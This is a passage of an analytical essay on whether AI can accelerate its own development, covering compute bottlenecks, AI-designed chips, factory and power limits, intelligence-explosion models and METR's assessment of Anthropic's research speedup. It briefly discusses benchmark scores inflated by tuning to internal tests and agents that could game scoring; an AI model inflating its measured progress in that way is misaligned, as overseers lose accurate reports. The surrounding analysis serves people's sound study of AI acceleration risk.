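With $T=100$, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training runs are too small to benefit. If compute then also grew to 1,000, capability would rise to 1,000,000. Under these assumptions, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could stall even if it discovered much better algorithms.

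Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that only a company with a fixed stock of chips would need. AI researchers facing such a limit might redirect their efforts and find ways to get more out of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. Nobody knows how much there is to find, but the slower progress at small scale is weak evidence that there is less than at large scale, since academics with few chips have had strong reason to look.

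The two large gains also differ in whether small experiments would have been enough to find them. The Transformer beat the LSTM by a wide margin even in the smallest tests, so a laboratory with few chips would have picked the right design, though it would have underestimated its value. The 2020 scaling rule was wrong partly because its developers extrapolated from models that were too small, and a laboratory that couldn't run larger tests might have kept following it.

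Gundlach and colleagues face the same problem. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated their figures for frontier training budgets. They also don't know which developers followed the 2020 rule. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the 88% figure.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Budgets and past trends can't separate the effect of chips from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, but an experiment could. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and seeing how many useful innovations they produce. They also suggest testing how well methods developed on small training runs work on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both labour and experimental compute across teams inside an AI company.

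The variation would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling the labour on a fixed number of chips raises effort by 33% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1. Research results are far too noisy to reveal that difference. With 100 times the labour, effort roughly doubles if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and rises tenfold if it is 1.

A company could give one team 100 times as many AI agents as another, which it couldn't do with human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour because it's cheaper, but the wider range of team sizes may be an even better reason. If a team with 100 times as many agents made little extra progress, it might be short of chips or good ideas. Giving some of those teams more compute would show which, because progress would speed up only if chips had been the limit.

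The hardest part is judging the results. An innovation that works on a small model still has to be tested on a large one, and as Ho and Whitfill note, a test at frontier scale takes a frontier training run. Only a few companies could run such a test, and they would have to divert chips from their own products and research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking them would cost almost nothing, but they would be guessing about conditions that few of them have seen.

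Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they wanted companies to provide, and Chan and colleagues wrote that more data were needed to settle the question. OpenAI has come closest, by accident, when it greatly increased the ratio of AI labour to other research compute within six months. It published how much its researchers used the agents, but not how many useful discoveries they made per chip before and after the change.

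## Designing, making and paying for chips

Chips limit AI research less if AI can help supply more of them. AI could improve chip design, help manufacture chips, or earn the money to buy them. These three loops run at different speeds, and each has its own weak point.

| Loop | Length of a round | Feedback | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves chip designs | One to two years, from first design to working data centre | Simulation within minutes to days, silicon only after months | Fabrication and testing, which faster design doesn't shorten |
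| AI and robots make more chips | Several years | Output and the share of chips that work | New factories, specialised machines and electricity |
| AI earns money that buys chips | A year or more, from payment to running chips | Revenue, and investors' guesses about future revenue | Investors' willingness to pay before the revenue arrives |

### From specification to silicon

A chip takes shape in six steps:

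1. Architects specify what the chip must do and estimate its speed with a model of the intended work.
2. Engineers describe the logic in a hardware language, at what they call register-transfer level (RTL), and simulate it to see if it computes the right results.
3. Software converts this code into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them.
4. Sign-off tools check the layout for timing, power and manufacturing rules. Engineers then send it to the factory, a moment known as tape-out.
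5. The factory makes the first chips, which takes months.
6. Engineers test the chips in the laboratory and then in complete systems.

All the feedback in the first four steps comes from simulation, and only the last step tests a physical chip. An agent can therefore try thousands of circuits before tape-out, much as AlphaEvolve tries thousands of programs, but it may get only one physical test a year. Simulated feedback is still external, since the model's assessment of its own circuit doesn't affect the result. But the simulation can be wrong about how the chip will behave, and fixing an error that isn't caught until step 6 requires new masks and another few months in the factory.

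*AIChipBench* (2026) shows how to make the simulated part hard to game. Agents write the RTL for an accelerator that runs a small language model. They can query a program that gives the correct outputs but can't read its code, and the benchmark grades a frozen copy of each design on a separate machine. The tasks are still far from a commercial product, and the reference design for one of them produces only about four tokens per second. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, describes a more open-ended case in which a system called Design Conductor 2.0 started from a research paper on compressing models' memory and designed an inference accelerator without human help.

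Commercial tools are moving the same way. In September 2026, Synopsys, the largest maker of chip design software, announced GPT-Synopsys, a model it is developing with OpenAI (Synopsys, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026), the model is meant to take a design from code to the layout of billions of transistors, and OpenAI hopes to save weeks or months per chip. Engineers will still approve the result, but only after it passes Synopsys's conventional sign-off tools. These checks are nearly the "ground truth" for a chip designer that the company's chief executive calls them, but the tools encode what engineers already know about how a factory's transistors behave, so they can't detect when a factory's process differs from its description.

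### AlphaChip and its critics

The longest dispute about AI in chip design is over AlphaChip, which Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie presented in *Nature* in 2021. Their method treats part of step 3 as a game. A neural network places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time on a grid, and another program fills in the small cells. The reward combines estimates of wire length, crowding and density, because full routing and timing checks would take too long after every game. The network first trains on other layouts, so in principle it gets better with each chip. The paper reported that the method matched or beat human experts in under six hours.

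In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's results. They reconstructed the parts of the code that Google hadn't released and compared Google's method with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. Annealing generally did better, and so did a commercial tool. They also found that Google's code started from a rough placement made by commercial software, which seemed to help it. The chip researcher Igor Markov added that outsiders couldn't check results obtained on Google's private designs. *Nature* attached a warning to Google's paper while it investigated, then removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum.

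Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego team had skipped the practice on other layouts, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and tested on older kinds of chip. They said the initial placement made no real difference. They also pointed to the method's use in three generations of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the first of these generations, with wires 3.2% shorter than human experts achieved, and 25 blocks in the third, with wires 6.2% shorter.

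The complaint about skipped practice is fair, because the method is meant to learn from earlier chips. But it also counts against AlphaChip's defenders, because the critics lacked the data and trained network they would have needed. Deployment shows that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing with the same computing budget would have done worse, because Google didn't manufacture the alternative. Either way, shortening the wires in some blocks of a chip by a few percent creates only a weak feedback loop. The claimed rise from 3.2% to 6.2% is more interesting, but the two figures come from different blocks on different chips.

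### Circuits that reached production

AI-designed circuits are no longer unusual in finished chips. NVIDIA reported that its Hopper processors, introduced in 2022, contain nearly 13,000 instances of arithmetic circuits designed with reinforcement learning. Google adopted AlphaEvolve's simplified version of an arithmetic circuit for a TPU.

The most ambitious case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, built with Broadcom to run trained language models. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Both figures are below the 18–24 months that AMD gave in 2024 as the earlier design cycle for AI chips, though AMD said competition had already cut that to 12. It is unclear how much of Jalapeño's speed came from AI, because OpenAI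 also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its own hardware and software teams, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

A chip also needs more work after its design is finished. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists the steps that remain after tape-out: validating the silicon, raising the share of working chips, integrating the system and maturing the software. If tape-out came 16 months after mid-2024 and OpenAI starts deployment at the end of 2026 as planned, those steps take about 14 months. An AI that designed chips instantly would then shorten the whole process from 23 months to 14, which would be very useful but less than a doubling of speed.

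AI can shorten some of the later steps, such as writing the efficient kernels that a new chip needs before it is of much use. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that engineers using an AI coding agent got three models outside their original plan running well on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as experts' code.

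The same article reports measurements from actual chips. On three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. Those ratios use the chips' rated power, not the electricity that complete systems drew. The advantage also depends heavily on the response speed required. On DeepSeek R1, it is 1.7 times when both systems run at peak throughput and 104 times when both must respond as quickly as the GB300 can, a setting in which the GB300 does very little work. The gains also reflect the entire design, most of which people conceived.

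OpenAI's November 2026 paper *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* isolates AI's contribution better. It covers work on Jalapeño's compute blocks, AMD hardware and processor cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set. OpenAI reports gains of up to about 14% in power, performance and area, the three quantities that chip designers trade off against each other. Such a gain is more significant in a production circuit that experts have already tuned than in a less optimised open design. A gain in one circuit may also improve the whole chip by less. For example, if a block uses 30% of a chip's power, cutting the block's power use by 14% saves the chip about 4%.

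OpenAI's Jalapeño chip helps with only part of AI research. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. The chip can run research agents and free other chips for experiments, but it can't do the large training runs that test whether an idea works.

### Factories, suppliers and power

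Better chip designs don't increase manufacturing capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre production line, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, so the chip competes with other companies' advanced chips for capacity. Today AI contributes to chip production mainly by raising demand. In the full version of the loop, AI-controlled robots would also build and run the factories.

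80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that AI chip production is roughly doubling every year. Manufacturers can achieve part of that growth by switching existing factories from phone chips to AI chips. Once AI chips take up most of the advanced capacity, further growth requires new factories. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Exyte, which builds chip factories, has estimated that construction typically takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. That gap suggests that permits, local experience and labour matter as much as engineering. AI might help to close the gap, but even 19 months is long compared with a software development cycle.

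Money alone can't quickly remove the bottlenecks further up the supply chain. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, but only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip features, and it ships only a few dozen a year. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Using robots to double the number of chip factories would achieve little until ASML, the memory makers and their suppliers had expanded too.

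Finished chips need electricity. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power at most 1.4 million Jalapeños at their rated 700 watts, with nothing left for cooling or networking. In December 2025 PJM, which runs the grid for all or parts of 13 American states, bought generating capacity for 2027–28 but fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Data centres can install their own gas turbines, but manufacturers of large turbines have years of orders to fill.

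Residents who object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills can stop a data center project even where the grid could power it. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. Many of the delayed projects will go ahead, or move elsewhere, so these sums overstate the lost computing power. More capable AI won't necessarily reduce this opposition and may well increase it.

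Power limits make the design loop more valuable. If a company can't get more electricity, a chip that does 1.7 times as much work per watt is as good as a 70% larger power supply. A company short of factory space would instead want more work per square millimetre of silicon. So the value of a better design depends on which input is scarcest.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes what could happen if AI and robots eventually take over all this work. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone drives rapid, accelerating progress. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to do the research behind better chips, at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. A full-stack explosion requires robots to build the factories as well.

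Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to start in that order. AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate their own training data, whereas much knowledge about making chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Chip research is also more varied, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been slow. The Synopsys deal fits this argument. OpenAI pays to learn how to use the design tools, but the two companies promise not to train on customers' data, which rules out the designs that would be most useful for training. However, the order applies to full automation. AI already helps with chips, though it can't yet do all software research, so the loops overlap from the start.

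The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

| Type of explosion | Chance that progress accelerates, if regulation and conflict don't interfere | Room to grow in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | About 75% | 18 |
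| Full-stack | About 90% | 23, or 32 with all the sun's energy |

Optimism about chips is based on their past progress. By 80,000 Hours' figures, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Each doubling of investment therefore brought almost five doublings of computing power, a far better return than the estimates for software. The semiconductor industry still needed ever more researchers, because faster chips didn't increase their number. If AI systems did the research, faster chips would allow more of them to run. But the historical investment paid for laboratories and equipment as well as research labor, so Forethought expects a lower return when only the labor increases. Returns will also fall as chips approach physical limits.

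The total of 23 orders of magnitude is the sum of several guesses. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts will take $10^{29}$ calculations, against about $10^{24}$ for a human's lifetime of learning. If the estimate for the brain is right, that gap shows that five orders of magnitude of improvement are possible. The other seven would require software to learn more efficiently than the brain, and Forethought calls them very uncertain. For chips, it expects about two orders of magnitude from today's kind of technology and another four from approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase a bit, though engineers have no design that comes close to that limit.

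The last five orders of magnitude come from building 100,000 times as many chips. If AI chips now draw 20 gigawatts, that many would draw 2,000 terawatts, roughly 100 times humanity's present energy use from all sources. Sunlight could in principle supply that much power, but only if people agreed to cover a noticeable part of the planet with solar panels. If the number of chips doubled every year, the expansion would take about 17 years.

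Leaving out the seven orders of magnitude beyond the brain and the four beyond today's chip technology still leaves 12, or a trillionfold increase in effective compute. Forethought's conclusion that physics won't stop the loops soon is therefore much safer than its estimate of the total. But physical limits determine only where growth must end, and a loop can fade long before that. Forethought equates roughly three orders of magnitude with one jump in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so if the past relationship holds, 12 would bring four such jumps rather than an AI that is a trillion times as capable.

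### The money that buys chips

The economic loop can run without AI doing any research. OpenAI describes it as a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, better models attract more customers and revenue, and that revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. 80,000 Hours suggests that if a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do the work of a professional, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and companies would spend trillions of dollars making more.

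So far, revenue has kept pace with computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies' computing power has grown by a factor of 3–4 a year and their revenue by a factor of 4–5. At the midpoints of those ranges, each 1% increase in computing power has come with about a 1.2% increase in revenue. The chips may not have caused all of the revenue growth, because algorithms also improved and businesses learned to use AI over the same period.

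Revenue is unusually reliable external feedback, since customers are spending their own money. But it may not grow in proportion to what AI can do. If many companies can offer the same digital professional, competition will push its price from $200 an hour towards the $2 it costs to run, and customers will keep most of the benefit. They might spend the savings on more AI or on something else. Customers also use AI for the most valuable tasks first, so the millionth digital lawyer brings in less revenue than the thousandth.

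Companies also have to order chips long before those chips earn anything, so they rely on investors for funding in the meantime. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models how this investment can sustain itself. In the model, AI acts like extra labour, which keeps investment profitable for longer than usual, and the gains go mostly to wealthy people who save much of them. Their savings make funding cheaper, which pays for more AI. High share prices support the boom, but a loss of confidence can cause the crash that investors fear. This feedback depends partly on what investors expect other investors to believe, because share prices reflect those expectations.

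Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, expects a crash, arguing that major AI firms can't recover their rising costs, that a price war is starting and that AI's effect on productivity will disappoint. The price war is a more serious threat to this loop than disappointing productivity. Even a technology that greatly benefits its users can fail to pay for its own expansion if its makers compete away the profit, as happened to many railway companies. A crash would interrupt orders for factories that take years to build, though the chips already installed would remain and might become cheaper for research.

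### Weak loops that accelerate together

These loops also reinforce one another. Better software earns money to buy chips, and more chips speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such connections can produce accelerating growth even if each loop would fade by itself. The paper's model combines a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

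A made-up example with two loops shows how this works. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software and $H$ the amount of computing power, both starting at 1:

$$\dot S=S^{0.8}H^{0.3},\qquad \dot H=S^{0.3}H^{0.8}$$

The exponents of 0.8 measure each loop's own strength, which is below the threshold of one. The exponents of 0.3 measure the links between the loops. More computing power speeds up software research, and better software earns revenue that buys more chips.

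If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the quality of software makes it improve $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement. Each doubling therefore takes 15% longer than the last. The same happens to computing power if software stays fixed. But if both double, each then grows $2^{1.1}$, or 2.14, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 7% less time than the last, even though neither loop has become stronger.

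With unequal loops, let $a$ and $d$ be their own strengths, both below one, and $b$ and $c$ the links between them. Growth accelerates if

$$bc>(1-a)(1-d)$$

In the example, $0.3\times0.3=0.09$ exceeds $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. Because the links are multiplied, a single weak one can make growth fade. If each 1% improvement in software raised chip purchases by only 0.1%, the left side would fall to 0.03, below the 0.04 on the right, even if chips helped research as much as before.

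The equations also leave out delays. Suppose the first doubling of software takes six months, and the extra chips it pays for take two and a half years to arrive. Until then, software improves on a fixed stock of chips, and its first four doublings take 6, 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. Anyone measuring software progress over those 30 months would see the loop weakening, even though growth might speed up once the new chips were running.

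In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A "singularity" here means that the equations reach infinity. Ord's argument about minimum generation times rules this out in reality, so the result is better read as a sign of very fast growth. Six years is only enough time for about two rounds of factory building in the United States, or almost four in Taiwan, so most of the early acceleration would have to come from software, better chip designs and factories that already exist or are under construction.

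Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is easier to meet in a software company than in a supply chain with one maker of lithography machines. Cunningham and colleagues include the same economic loop in their model. They say revenue could relieve shortages of computing power and data, but electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may still limit how much computing power money can buy.

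## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

All of these loops run at once inside an AI company. Company-wide figures reflect their combined effect, but also the effects of new staff and anything else that changed over the same period.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most on this question. The daily amount of code merged per engineer at the company stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, it was about eight times the 2024 level. Claude's share of the merged code rose from the low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80%.

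Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which made those errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make the fixes, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, since it wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job.

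Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what eight times as much code would imply if each line were as good and concise as before 2025. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. For example, if coding and other work have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. If half of the code is padding, output only doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

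In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work, though. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial from early 2025 in which software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded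 that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Working faster does not always produce more value, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. For example, a programmer might build a chart viewer in an hour instead of a day, but the company gains little if nobody needed the viewer.

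Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines what it would mean for AI to make Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Anthropic would value having AI as much as having no AI but all its technical staff doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thinks a gain this large is very unlikely. He calculates that it would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

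By August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report said that AI had made the company's research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

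OpenAI has said less about speed. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026. OpenAI could reach that goal, which is about what an agent can do, without its models improving any faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask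 to use those models.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. But other researchers could have debated what it showed.

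Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

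The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A steeper line over one year can have two causes. Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. The pace may have changed for good, or the old pace may have continued with a single extra jump of nine points, perhaps from one unusually large model. Only later models can show which, because the index would keep rising by 19 points a year if the change was lasting and return to 10 if it was a single jump. METR also included unreleased models, dating each to when most employees could use it, and these made a lasting change look more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could still have attributed the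 steeper line to a single jump at Mythos Preview, and that adding the internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so if the hardest tasks are spaced further apart on its scale, the models that solve them gain more points and recent progress looks faster. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption, and METR found that most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore leaves open the possibility that the pace has hardly changed.

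Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, and any company that recovers from a slow stretch appears to accelerate.

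The public figures are therefore better evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling. METR's central estimate also relies on interviews and on evidence that readers can't see, and METR admits that this makes readers rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

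### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen by only about a fifth without it. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

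Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI was speeding up their research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, experiments that are faster to set up may still have to wait for chips.

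That wait is central to the main published objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that training compute and research compute are different things, and METR excluded only the former as an explanation. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's for the pace of software progress, a Cobb-Douglas function of effective research labour $L$ and research compute $K$:

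$$\text{pace}\propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplies effective labour by four and compute stays the same, the pace is multiplied by $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.1. If compute also quadruples, so does the pace. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI reduces AI's share to 44%.

The formula also shows why a doubling is hard to explain by AI labour alone. Greenblatt's factor of 1.75 for overall progress is lower than 2.1 because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which don't grow faster when researchers work faster. The two numbers are consistent if software accounts for about two thirds of progress. Overall progress would then double only if software advanced 2.5 times as fast. That would take more than five times the effective labour if research compute stayed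 fixed, but only 2.5 times if compute grew in step with labour.

However, Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives. The company may not have been able to get that many chips, or may have needed them to serve customers. If labour quadrupled but compute only doubled, AI's share of the combined gain would be 71%, and if compute grew by about half, it would be 80%. Anthropic's compute was also already growing quickly before October 2025. Steady growth can't explain a faster pace, so only extra growth in research compute counts towards the acceleration.

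The two estimates also answer somewhat different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, then both the extra labour and the extra compute can be credited to AI when asking what would have happened without it. Working out what would happen if a government capped research compute requires Tadepalli's split, which he argues supports such limits.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It has two conditions. Capabilities must advance, or be about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and research automation, rather than more compute or other inputs, must plausibly be the cause. In an early November investor filing, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold imminently.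 Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, believes the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition harder to meet, but since AI only has to be a plausible cause, a share of 44% might still be enough.

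### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

Anthropic was adding people and chips, so its faster pace doesn't show that progress would keep speeding up without those additions. Even a speedup that came entirely from AI could be a one-time boost that fades. Suppose the return to research effort, $r$, is one. If agents double research effort once, software improves twice as fast at first, but the pace falls back to its original level by the time software is twice as good.

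By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. At 15% per point, research productivity doubles about every five points, which is roughly the index gain that once accompanied a doubling of METR's time horizon.

For the actual return, they used the reported uplift of AI engineers since the launch of coding agents. With a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 index points, the calculation is

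$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

or about 9% a point. Research productivity has then doubled every eight points instead of every five. On this estimate AI does speed up research, but each gain in capability adds too little to keep the acceleration going without more people or chips.

The 9% depends on self-reports like those in Anthropic's poll. If engineers had really become only twice as productive, the return would be about 4%. If they had become four times as productive but research compute had stayed fixed, Greenblatt's formula would give a 2.1-fold gain in research and a return of about 5%. For the return to reach 15% over the same 16 points, engineers would have to become more than nine times as productive. The 12-fold gain from the October Slack polls would exceed that, but the index had also risen further by then.

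The 9% is also an average over all sixteen points, while the condition depends on the return from the latest ones. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight multiplied that by 3.1. Productivity would still have risen about fourfold, an average of 9% a point, but the return would have been 3% a point in the first half and 15% in the second. The loop would then already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

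The test covers only the feedback loop through research, not the one in which revenue pays for more chips. It also doesn't account for shortages of power or capital, or for governments restricting the use of AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat their result as tentative. A plausible change in the self-reported uplift alone could move the return from well below the threshold to close to it.

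### Whether benchmarks can measure acceleration

METR's 1.9 and the 15% threshold are both based on index points, so anything that raises scores without raising ability affects both. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. If so, its models would score higher on its own index than on Epoch AI's independent tests.

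Tuning models to benchmarks can create a false acceleration if the amount of tuning increases over time. If true ability rises by 10 points in a year while the inflation from tuning grows from zero to five, the index rises by 15 points, 1.5 times the real pace. A constant inflation of three points for every model would make the line higher but no steeper. Inflation could easily grow as agents learn to build practice tasks, since tasks that resemble a benchmark are among the easiest to specify and score.

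Real but narrow gains can also mislead. An index based mainly on well-specified tasks would keep rising even if choosing experiments had become the bottleneck.

The index has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, when coding agents barely existed. A steeper trend is therefore evidence of recursive self-improvement only if other causes can be ruled out. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers chance, companies catching up with one another, larger training runs and a burst of progress in agentic skills, as well as AI's help with research. Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than its predecessors, and Anthropic credited its gains to human research. METR's conclusion is stronger than a trend line because METR had access to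 compute and staffing data.

Other measures point the same way but have similar weaknesses. Anthropic notes that the time horizon, which used to double every seven months, now doubles about every four, or 1.75 times as fast. But the longest horizons already exceed the range of METR's tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

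Revenue is harder to inflate by tuning for benchmarks. By Todd's figures, the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 his data covered. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up a growing share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company starts with nine units of revenue and triples them every year, and another starts with one and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

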